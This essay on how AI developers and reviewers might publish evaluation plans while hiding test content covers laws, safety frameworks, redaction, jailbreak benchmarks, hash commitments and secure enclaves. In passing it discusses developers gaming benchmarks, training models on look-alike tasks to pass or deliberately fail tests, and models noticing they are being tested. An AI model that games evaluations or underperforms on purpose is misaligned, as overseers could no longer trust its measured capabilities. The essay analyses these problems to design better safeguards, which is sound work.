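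The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists transparency reports before a model's release and publication of audit results, but no duty to publish a test plan in advance. Developers will have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, according to Carahsoft's vendor summary, *Illinois SB 315*.

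An audit could reveal what a transparency report leaves out, such as that a developer ran a test five times and reported one score. But if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, a vague framework will make the audit easier to pass. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics and criteria. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A company that released four models in a year could have sold three of them for months before the auditor looked at any.

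#### Voluntary commitments

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge does not require them to publish any of the findings.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo Research are more specific about disclosure, since both limit what the company can have removed. Apollo's advance list of claims to test is closer to a public evaluation plan than anything in the laws, but it covers OpenAI's internal use of its models and doesn't set a threshold for releasing one. The companies could also end these arrangements more easily than they could avoid a legal requirement.

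### What developers promise in their frameworks

The laws leave so much to the developer's framework that what they require in practice depends on what developers choose to put in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in other high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

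Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good it was, so these percentages don't measure how safe the companies are. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It might be fairer to compare each company with the best existing practice. A company that adopted that practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

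The part of the assessment most relevant to evaluation plans is risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and measuring whether a model has reached them. The median score on that part was 17%. Even a combination of the companies' best practices would score only 39%, compared with 75% for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies could copy much of what they lack in governance from one another, but they would have to develop more of their testing commitments themselves.

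All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured their risk relative to competitors. If a framework allows a developer to release a risky model because its rivals have released similar ones, for example, readers can't tell in advance what result would stop the release.

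Such a framework is also hard to break. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These laws give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. The fines are probably only a modest incentive, since $1 million is less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to face these duties, but a violation could also embarrass the company.

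A company's disclosures may be better or worse than its framework promises. Anthropic published how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested at different stages of training, detail that California's law wouldn't clearly require. A company can also test rigorously without having committed to do so. But when a disclosure is voluntary, readers can't tell whether the company would have published a worse result.

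The assessment describes the frameworks as they stood in 2025. California has since required large developers to review theirs at least once a year, so scores for individual companies may be out of date. The law also addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. California now requires developers to publish a justification for any material change, though the justification may still be inadequate. In the EU, developers must record the reasons for each change in a log with version numbers and dates. The AI Office gets the log, but the public may get only a summary.

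### Whether redactions empty the duties

California and New York let developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Broad use of these exceptions could leave the publication duties with little effect. A developer could call an elicitation technique a trade secret, or say that publishing a list of dangerous tasks would threaten public safety. Neither state specifically lists preventing test contamination as a reason, but a developer could probably redact test questions under one of the existing grounds.

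The usual defense of publishing less detail is that regulators still receive the full text and can hold the developer to account. This is mostly true in the EU. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, and the model report with only the redactions that national security laws require. For example, a US developer might have to leave out the results of a classified US test. The AI Office also needs enough experts to read what it receives. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

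California and New York require a developer to describe what it redacted and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and to keep the full text for five years. The sections on redaction don't require it to send that text to the state. The state could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit, but officials, who until then see only what the public sees, would first need some reason to think that the redacted passage mattered.

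Illinois might do better, because its auditors should be able to read the redacted passages. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing summaries or redacted versions of audit reports and giving the full versions to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Still, an outsider who has read the full text can say whether a redaction hides anything important, as METR did after investigating the attack on Hugging Face. If Illinois officials receive only the redacted report, they'll have to rely on the auditor's judgement of what the redactions hide.

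The critic is right that the duties are weak, but mainly because California and New York require only summaries of risk assessments, not because they allow redaction. A developer with something to hide would usually do better to leave it out of the summary than to redact it. Suppose a developer gave the model five attempts at each task and knows that ten would have put it over the threshold. The developer would have to describe and justify blacking out the number of attempts, but it could omit the number without explanation unless the omission made the summary misleading.

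Requiring the summary to include specific facts, such as the threshold, the number of attempts and the number of runs, would address this. If some details are too sensitive to publish, developers could file the full text with the state when they publish the redacted version. They already have to keep the full text, and both states' laws provide a confidential channel for the summaries on internal use. A developer could use the same channel to file its plan for a particular model before testing begins.

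## Publishing methods while withholding test material

California and New York let developers decide how much detail to put in a summary. Truong and colleagues propose a general rule of publishing the design of an AI model test and keeping its content private. The design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. The content includes the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method for combining results into an overall score.

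Truong and colleagues follow the example of the SAT, an admissions test for American universities. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that AI tests need stricter secrecy, because a company running its own model receives every question in full, whereas students remember few of them.

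A more important difference for safety tests is that it is harder to check what scores predict. The College Board can wait a few years and see how students with high scores did at university. A reviewer who sets a threshold of 20 hacking tasks has no record of what happened after earlier models that scored 20 were released, and wouldn't want to release models just to find out. The reviewer can publish only much weaker evidence, such as apprentices' scores on the same tasks and experts' reasons for thinking that the tasks resemble real attacks.

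Existing AI tests follow the rule to different degrees. Stanford publishes nearly everything in its HELM suite, which has 42 scenarios and seven types of measurement, although some items in the medical version are withheld to protect patients. By contrast, Scale AI, which also supplies training data to AI developers, keeps the questions behind its SEAL rankings secret and excludes models that may already have seen them. Truong and colleagues praise SEAL for sharing its methods openly but rate the openness of its design as only low to moderate, because the public sees broad task categories and few specifics. "Public design" can evidently mean anything from a page of general description to a full specification.

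### Which thresholds to hide

Truong and colleagues argue that scoring thresholds and the method of combining results should also stay hidden. Their main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors constantly supply new questions but the ranking formula is public and fixed. They argue that this encourages companies to optimise for the ranking instead of general quality.

However, the abuse Truong and colleagues describe there, Meta's private testing of 27 variants, doesn't depend on knowing the formula. A company that sees 27 scores can pick the highest however the site calculated them. Keeping the formula secret would not have prevented this, and it would have made the ranking harder for everyone else to check. Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point, since elsewhere they list scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things to publish.

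Marking thresholds are more worth withholding than release thresholds. A marking threshold determines whether a single answer counts, for example how confident an AI judge must be before it labels a reply unsafe. Someone who knows it can tune a model's replies to fall just on the safe side. A release threshold determines how many such answers stop a release. Hiding it from the public protects very little, because the developer that signed the plan already knows it, and outsiders would lose their simplest way to check whether the developer kept its word.

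### What each partial form protects and reveals

#### Sample questions

A reviewer who has published the methods can also publish a few of the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. The standard requires at least one example question with an answer. The developer may black out dangerous parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The standard's made-up example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows that the model has to write a detailed protocol and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

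Publishing a sample keeps the other questions secret but reveals their format, which helps a developer write look-alikes. The sample can also mislead, because whoever publishes it can choose a flattering example. Under STREAM, a developer has to state whether the example is representative to get full marks, but readers have to take the developer's word for it. A reviewer could avoid selective publication by writing 105 tasks, publishing five at random, and testing the model on the other 100. GIM's problems took 11 hours each, and at that rate the extra five would take about 55 hours.

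#### A public part and a hidden part

AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) reports that AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. The public set lets outsiders read many real prompts and complain about bad ones, and it lets developers find weaknesses before the official test.

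Developers can also use the practice set as good training material. *LLM Olympiad* objects that they can over-optimise for a particular task even if half the questions are hidden. Comparing scores on the two sets exposes memorisation much better than it exposes training on similar questions, which raises both scores. For a safeguard test, such training may be partly beneficial, because a model that learns to refuse the practice prompts may also refuse similar requests from real users.

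Splitting a small test also makes its result less reliable. Suppose the reviewer in the cyber plan published 50 of the 100 tasks and held the release if the model solved at least 10 of the other 50. A model that truly solves 22% of such tasks would avoid a hold about 31% of the time, compared with a little over 25% if all 100 tasks counted.

#### Public, semi-private and private sets

The ARC visual puzzles come in three sets: a public one, a semi-private one that has passed through companies' interfaces, and a private one. The organisers don't share the private set, so they can use it to test only systems they run themselves.

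Evaluators therefore cannot use the most secure set to test the models that people are most curious about, unless the developers hand over those models. A much lower score on the private puzzles would reveal that a company had trained on the semi-private ones, but sending the private puzzles through the company's interface would make them semi-private too.

A reviewer testing for dangerous capabilities could still benefit from a private reserve of tasks, such as 50 that no company has received. If a model scores suspiciously low on the usual tasks, the reviewer can use the reserve once to check the result and then write a new set.

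#### Hidden tests that become public after use

*LLM Olympiad* proposes an exam for AI models, modelled on the international science olympiads. It would work like this:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the format of answers, the time limits, the permitted tools and the method of scoring. They keep the tasks secret, and even the types of task.
2. Each entrant commits to one version of its model before anyone outside the organising committee sees a task.
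3. The organisers test every model with the same software. If they find a scoring error, they disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.
4. They publish the results and, two to four weeks later, the tasks and the code.

The secrecy protects one round of scores. After that, anyone can check the tasks for errors or train a new model on them. The second step is the proposal's weak point. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the organisers have only a version number and the developer's promise, and can't tell if the developer sends the questions to a different system. *LLM Olympiad* recommends reporting such results separately, as less certain than those for models the organisers run. The paper is a proposal and doesn't report on an actual event.

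Hiding the types of task makes it harder to train on similar ones, but goes against Truong and colleagues' advice to publish the design. People who didn't know that the cyber plan consisted of capture-the-flag tasks couldn't object in advance that it ignores phishing. Losing that chance to object matters little in a contest, but it is serious for a safety plan that determines whether a model goes on sale.

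Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) already publish their test questions after one round of testing and mark them as expired. Their system, ArxivRoll, described in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, is supposed to build a new test every six months from recent research papers. The model being tested has to put the shuffled sentences of a passage in order, choose which sentences fill the gaps in a passage, or choose which passage comes next.

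This needs almost no human work, and the results are stable. When Liang and colleagues generated a test 32 times from the same papers, one small model's scores had a standard deviation of less than a point. Model rankings also agreed moderately well with Chatbot Arena's (rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.76).

It's less clear what the test measures. Phi4-Reasoning chose the right sentence order in computer science papers only about 2% of the time, while random guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time. Models could write at most 50 tokens, so one that reasons at length may have run out before answering. The questions also may not have been entirely new to the models. The edition in the paper is labelled 2024b, but Liang and colleagues used it to test models released in 2025, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, whose training data could have included the underlying papers.

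#### Full access for a few outsiders

Finally, the reviewer could show everything to a few outsiders who have a security clearance or a confidentiality agreement, and publish their conclusions. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes methodology reviews, which suit an evaluation plan well. Outside experts read the test's design and scoring rules and ask, for example, whether capture-the-flag exercises test real attacking ability or just puzzle-solving. The report says this is most valuable early, while the designers can still change the test.

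A methodology review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. AISI and OpenAI accidentally gave their agents impossible tasks that might have looked solvable to a reviewer, so cleared outsiders should try to solve some of the tasks as well as read them.

This arrangement reveals the least to the public and depends the most on trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, wants outside assessors to receive only the information they need. That is a natural position for such a group, but it would make it easy to withhold something important. The Forum also notes that few people have both deep knowledge of a dangerous field and skill in testing AI models, which makes independent experts even harder to find.

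### How two standards handle sensitive detail

#### STREAM

STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. The criteria cover the threat a test is about, the number and format of the questions, marking, elicitation, the results with their margins of error, the comparison with human experts, and the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

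If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can leave it out without losing marks, as long as it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. For instance, a developer that used secret methods to get past its model's safeguards could describe them to AISI and publish AISI's opinion on whether the elicitation was rigorous.

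How much an attestation improves on a bare redaction depends on its content. STREAM generally requires only an attestation "relevant to this information". Readers would learn far less from "we received the document" than from "we read it and agree that the attempts were thorough".

STREAM's treatment of thresholds is closer than Truong and colleagues' rule to what an evaluation plan needs. For full marks on one criterion, a developer must publish the range of scores that would indicate the presence or absence of a dangerous capability, and state whether it chose the range before or after running the test. Another criterion covers which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

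But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can apparently get full marks for disclosing that it chose the threshold after testing. It also applies to reports on finished tests, so a developer could follow it fully without publishing anything before the results were in.

#### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark measures how much worse a model behaves when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, to eight downloadable models, both directly and in disguised forms. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the direct requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

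| | Public | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories of jailbreak | The specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code |
| Marking | The marking guide, the rules for violations and the measured error rates | The AI judges, their instructions, the marking thresholds and the method of combining judgements |
| Results | Each model's overall grade, and results for each type of harm and attack averaged across models | Each model's results for each type of harm and attack |

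Most of this division makes sense. Maple and colleagues hide the marking thresholds, as Truong and colleagues recommend, but publish how often the automated marking is wrong. For most readers, the error rate is more useful than the threshold because it shows directly how far to trust a grade. Publishing it also doesn't help a developer tune a model's replies.

The gap between the two rates averages 7.57 percentage points across all eight models, but about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If every model counts equally, the other five must have averaged slightly below zero, so disguising the requests made them no more likely to misbehave. The overall average therefore describes neither group well. Readers can see that jailbreaks produced many more unsafe replies about weapons, but not which models gave them.

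Results for individual models would be useful both to a company choosing a model and to an attacker. Maple and colleagues judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically cause, and assumed that it could not be undone. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each model in future, because specialists told them this would help organisations working against it.

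The researchers have another reason for withholding besides danger. They decided that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and their automated marking isn't yet accurate enough to provide proper ones. Some of the secrecy therefore reflects a weakness in the test, as sceptics tend to suspect, but in this case the researchers disclosed the weakness themselves.

Averages can also reveal a single model's result when a test is repeated. If a future edition added a ninth model and changed nothing else, anyone could calculate that model's weapons result as nine times the new average minus eight times the old one. MLCommons plans to change the attacks and the choice of models in the next edition, which would prevent an exact calculation, but a reviewer that repeats the same test should watch for this risk.

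In practice, outsiders still have limited access. So far, one of MLCommons' own member organisations has reviewed how the researchers implemented the attacks. Member organisations have some independence from the researchers, but less than an outside auditor would.

### A disclosure schedule for the cyber plan

Suppose the developer and the reviewer sign the cyber plan on March 1, and the developer hands over the model on June 1 and hopes to release it on July 1. The reviewer plans to use the same tasks on other models and retire the tasks the following March. The schedule below is one way to combine the partial forms.

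| Line of the plan | Public on March 1 | Hidden at first | When the hidden part becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The type of attacker, the target, the comparison with an apprentice and the risks that the plan leaves out | Detailed analysis of how an attack could work | A redacted version on July 1, and the rest possibly never |
| Tasks | The number and types of task, and how the reviewer chose them | 105 tasks and their answers | Five tasks drawn by lot on July 1, and the rest at retirement, except any that use unfixed flaws in real software |
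| Elicitation budget | Ten working days, five attempts per task, a single run, 30 practice tasks and the kinds of tools | The final prompts and settings | At retirement |
| Scoring | The rule, including no credit for partial progress and how to count cheating | The format of the flags and the checks for cheating | At retirement |
| Threshold | 20 out of 100, and how apprentices did on the same tasks | Nothing | |
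| Decision rule | A hold at 20 or more, and a definition of "adequate" safeguards | Nothing | |
| Results | What the reviewer will publish, and when | The score, the outcome on each task and the logs | Whether the model reached 20 on July 1, and the rest at retirement |

Cleared outsiders would see all the hidden parts of the plan from March 1. They would read the tasks and try some of them in March and April, leaving May for repairs. The developer would see everything in the plan except the tasks, the answers, the flag format and the checks for cheating.

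Publishing the risk and the methods in March gives critics three months to object before the test begins. The five sample tasks can wait until July because their main purpose is to show outsiders what the test was like, and publishing them earlier would help developers write similar tasks. The reviewer should choose the five at random before the test, so that nobody can pick tasks that suit the result.

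The July announcement reveals only whether the model reached the threshold, because exact scores would help developers fit later models to the same hidden tasks. This falls short of STREAM, which requires a report to give the average score and its margin of error. However, STREAM allows an outsider's statement to replace a detail if the developer reasonably believes that publishing the detail would be against the public interest, and this exception might apply here. The reviewer could instead publish the score in July and retire the tasks after a single use, if it can afford to write new ones.

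The plan also needs a deadline in case the developer postpones the release. Otherwise, the developer could keep a bad result secret by never deciding whether to release the model. The reviewer could promise to announce by October 1 whether the model reached the threshold, whatever the developer does.

### Objections to the compromise

#### Developers can train on look-alikes

A developer that knows only the methods can still train its model on look-alikes, either to pass the test or to fail it.

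One experiment suggests that hiding the tasks still helps a good deal. *LLM Olympiad* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote new school mathematics problems with the same design as a popular public test. For models in two families, accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems, so part of their success on the public test had come from its particular questions. But the experiment can't show how much of the remaining accuracy came from practice on similar problems, which would have helped on both tests.

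The reviewer can also make look-alikes less useful. It could publish a list of ten kinds of software weakness and choose five at random for the test after the developer has handed over the model. A developer that wanted its model to fail would have to train it to fail on all ten, which would probably make it noticeably worse at legitimate security work. However, the reviewer would have to write tasks for all ten and would use only half of them each time.

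The developer that signed the plan has already read the methods, so the objection applies mainly to other developers that will take the same test later. It seems a better argument for varying the tasks than for keeping the methods secret.

#### The hidden tasks may not match the description

The reviewer could publish a description and then write tasks that don't fit it. Tasks of the wrong difficulty could do more damage than tasks on the wrong topics, though outsiders would probably worry about topics first. Suppose apprentices solved 20% of an early draft of the tasks, and the reviewer then replaced the easiest ones. Everything the reviewer had published about the types of task would still be true, but apprentices might solve only 12% of the final version. A model as good as an apprentice would then score about 12%, far below the threshold of 20%, and the developer could release it.

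STREAM addresses this by requiring developers to disclose important differences between the test humans took and the one the model took. For the cyber plan, cleared outsiders should confirm that the apprentices attempted the final tasks. They could also read all 100 tasks to check their topics. With thousands of hidden prompts, as in AILuminate, they would have to rely on a random sample, but it could be small. If one prompt in ten didn't fit the description, a sample of 20 would include at least one such prompt about 88% of the time.

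Publishing the tasks when they are retired lets everyone else check the work of the reviewer and the cleared outsiders. By then the model may have been on sale for eight months, so the check comes too late to prevent a bad release, but expecting it gives the reviewer and the outsiders a reason to be careful.

#### Someone has to keep writing new tests

A reviewer that publishes its tasks after each use needs a new set every time. At 11 hours per task, a set of 100 takes 1,100 hours to write. Testing four models a year would therefore take 4,400 hours, about the full-time work of two and a half people. The total could be much higher, because building simulated computer networks probably takes longer than writing reasoning problems.

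The timetable is also demanding. *LLM Olympiad* suggests a pilot of five to ten types of task with 100 to 500 questions each. The stages, from the call for tasks to the release of the code, would take 15 to 22 weeks if run one after another. An organisation could do this two or three times a year at most, and a developer with a finished model won't want to wait for the next round.

ArxivRoll generates new questions automatically with little effort, but its tasks, such as putting sentences in order, are very different from hacking into a power station. A reviewer could use software to vary the details of hacking tasks, though someone would still have to check that the new versions work and are about as difficult as the old ones.

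Rotation is probably a better solution for most reviewers. The reviewer could publish and replace 25 of the 100 tasks each year, with about 275 hours of work, instead of retiring them all at once. If it chose the first batches at random, outsiders would get a fair sample of real tasks every year. But some tasks would stay in use for four years and, with four models tested a year, be used in up to 16 tests. Developers would have more chances to learn from the results, so the reviewer would need to be stricter about revealing scores.

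Rotation doesn't work for tasks that are too dangerous to ever publish, which may include many biological ones. The reviewer replaces these tasks only when they leak or stop being useful, which costs less than rotation, but the public never sees them and has to rely permanently on the cleared outsiders.

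## Proving that a hidden plan was fixed in advance and followed

If a reviewer can never publish its tasks, the public has to rely on someone's word for what they contain, but not for when the reviewer wrote them. It is easy to prove that a secret document hasn't changed since a certain date, but harder to prove that a developer's model was tested as the document describes.

### Hash commitments

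A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For the invented cyber plan, a hash commitment would work like this:

1. The developer and the reviewer save the final text of the plan as a file.
2. They generate a random number about 77 digits long and add it to the file.
3. They compute the hash of the combined file. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the result is 64 characters long.
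4. They publish the code somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or a public register, and keep the plan and the number secret.
5. Later, they publish the plan and the number. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties such a scheme needs. It must be hiding, meaning the code reveals nothing about the document, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly pass off two different documents as the source of the same code.

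The random number keeps the plan hidden. Without it, an outsider who had guessed everything except the threshold could compute the hash for every threshold from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The hash function makes the commitment binding. To raise the threshold from 20 to 30 after a bad score, the parties would need a second file with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

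A matching hash leaves several things unproven:

- The plan may be bad. The code for a careful plan looks no different from the code for one with 30 broken tasks.
- The parties may not have followed it. Readers can check this only once the plan is open, and the parties could simply never open it, so they should announce an opening date along with the code.
- There may be rival plans. A reviewer could commit to 11 versions with thresholds from 15 to 25, and open whichever one gives the result it wants.
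- Someone may have seen results first. The date shows only that the plan existed by then.

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) tested whether AI training data contains official texts with known mistakes. He hashed his plan for each step and recorded the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. For three steps, the ledger's timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have only his own logs as evidence that the plan came first.

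Gracia also changed a search rule after it failed a check and didn't timestamp the new version. His headline figure depends on the new version. Readers know this because he disclosed the plans and listed every departure from them. The hash didn't force him to follow the plans, but it would have made hiding a departure much riskier.

### Opening one task at a time

With a single hash, an auditor can't check one task without seeing the whole file. A Merkle tree, which is a hash built from other hashes, avoids this. With four tasks, the reviewer would build one as follows:

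1. It adds a different random number to each task and hashes the results, which gives the codes A, B, C and D.
2. It joins A and B and hashes them to get E, then does the same with C and D to get F.
3. It joins E and F and hashes them to get the root, the only code it publishes.

To open the third task, the reviewer gives an auditor that task, its random number, and the codes D and E. The auditor computes C from the task and its random number, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If this root matches the published one, the task was in the original set. The auditor learns nothing about the wording of the other three.

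Opening one of *n* items takes log₂ *n* extra codes, rounded up, according to the formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data markets. Opening one of 100 tasks would therefore take seven extra codes.

The reviewer could include the plan's other hidden parts in the tree, and open the final prompts without opening the tasks. The cyber plan sets aside May for repairing faulty tasks, so the reviewer would commit to the hidden methods on March 1 and to the tasks at the end of May, just before the developer hands over the model.

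#### An audit of the cyber plan

Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks are faulty, and an auditor opens 25 at random. The chance that all 25 are sound is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (66/76) ≈ 4.8%,

so the auditor opens at least one faulty task about 95% of the time. If only five tasks are faulty, the figure is 77%, and if only one is, it is 25%. An auditor who finds nothing wrong therefore has good evidence that the test isn't riddled with errors, but not that it is free of them.

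An auditor may also open a faulty task and miss the fault. If they recognise 70% of the faults in the tasks they open, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to about 86%.

The audit works only if the sample is random. A reviewer that chose the 25 tasks could avoid the bad ones, and if an auditor chose them, everyone else would have to trust the auditor. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) propose NoCherry, a system that builds the audit step *Benchmarking is Broken* suggested. It uses a random beacon, a network that publishes a random number every three seconds, which nobody can predict or control. The owner of the tasks first registers their hashes with several independent servers. A beacon number generated after registration then determines which tasks the owner must open. If the owner fails to open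 any of them, the audit fails.

An owner could still cheat by registering the same tasks several times, with different random numbers, and keeping the most favorable draw. If each audit catches the faults with probability *P*, an owner with *g* secret attempts escapes detection with probability 1 − *P*^*g*. For the cyber plan, five attempts would raise the chance of escape from about 5% to 22%. To prevent this, NoCherry has everyone agree on a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one set of hashes under that name. The same rule would stop a reviewer from secretly committing to 11 rival plans.

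The protection holds if at least one of the required servers is honest and the beacon is secure. Karamuk and colleagues have tested NoCherry only on their own machines. NoCherry uses a plain list of hashes instead of a Merkle tree, which is fine for 100 tasks because each hash adds only 67 bytes.

The reviewer has to replace the 25 tasks once the public has seen them. If it already replaces 25 a year, it could let the beacon choose which ones, and the audit would add almost no work. For tasks too dangerous to publish, the reviewer could show the sample only to a cleared auditor. But if cleared outsiders can read all 100 tasks, that is a better check than any sample.

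Sampling the committed tasks, however extensively, also cannot prove that the reviewer used them. A reviewer could commit to 100 excellent tasks, let an auditor inspect them, and then test the model on 100 different ones.

### Keeping both the test and the model secret

Running the test requires both the reviewer's tasks and the developer's model, but neither side wants to share what it has with the other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem, which they define as arising when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private.

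The developer has reason to worry, since a leaked model could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a hostile state. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven security risks of letting outsiders test a model, including theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They say these risks lead developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

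It is less obvious why a developer would need to see the tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. But the developer may want to watch the evaluator to make sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and isn't trying to copy the model. Anyone watching closely enough to check this will probably see the tasks too.

There is also a case for letting the developer see more. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows, but they would be more independent.

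Bucknall and colleagues think that current practice protects the developer better than the evaluator, partly because testing was voluntary and a developer that disliked the terms could refuse to take part. They add that many proposed solutions also neglect the evaluator's privacy. One solution that needs no new technology is a neutral third party that both sides trust with their secrets. But the developer would have to give up some control, and the two sides might struggle to agree on a third party.

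#### No-logging agreements and canary strings

The usual no-logging promise works with models of any size, but the evaluator can't check that the developer keeps it. Some developers sell "zero data retention" to certain customers, but Bucknall and colleagues say it's unclear whether these developers use it for outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify that they comply.

A canary string is a long random marker that helps developers filter test files out of their training data. It also offers a weak check on what a later model was trained on. If the model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data probably included a file containing it.

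Canary strings work best against accidents. If someone copies a task into a forum post without the string, or translates it, the developer's filter will miss that version. A developer that wants to train on the test can delete the string first, and one that wants its model to fail could use the string to find the tasks. Checking whether a model can complete the string doesn't prove whether it saw the test, because it may have learned the string from a web page about canary strings, or may have seen the test and still be unable to complete the string.

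#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that keeps its data encrypted, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip can produce a signed hash of the software running in the enclave. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip, so a fake enclave can't forge it. The developer and the evaluator can each check that the hash matches the one they expect before they send anything.

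*Double Blind Evals*, a paper from November 2026, describes how to use an enclave to test a model that its developer won't share, with tasks that the evaluator won't share:

1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the signed hash of the software.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
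4. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its tasks, along with the code to run them. Each may black out secret parts of its code, but the software checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Both sides approve the code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

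The researchers, many of whom work at Google, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The prompts came from an AILuminate reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The paper reports no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not the model.

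The paper puts the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia blog post and reporting no measurement of its own. If that figure is right, it would add less than half a day to a ten-day test. The researchers say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

An enclave protects the tasks as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't work together against the evaluator. In this pilot, however, the cloud company was Google, which also made the model. AVERI had to trust Google in several other ways too:

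- Google couldn't rewrite all of the code that runs Gemini using open-source parts, so nobody outside could fully check that it didn't copy the prompts. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code to confirm that it matched.

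According to the paper, the method gives "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer doesn't receive the prompts. That seems too strong for the pilot, because Google's unchecked code handled the prompts inside the enclave. There's no sign that Google took them, but a cautious reviewer would treat those prompts as semi-private from now on. Running the test on another company's cloud would remove one of these problems, but the developer would then have to trust that company with its model.

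The pilot was still a big advance on the previous one. In 2024, the UK institute and Anthropic tried an enclave with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. The next step is harder, because this pilot used a single Nvidia chip and the largest models need many chips spread over several machines. For a hacking test, the evaluator would also have to build a simulated network inside the enclave for the agent to attack.

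#### Proofs of computation

The last option, a zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of trust in chips. It lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. For example, a developer could publish a hash commitment to its model and then prove that an answer came from that model. This would stop the developer from testing one model and selling another.

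The developer must commit to the model before seeing the tasks. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* sets out a procedure in which the developer sees the audit data before committing, which would give a dishonest developer time to build a model specially for the audit.

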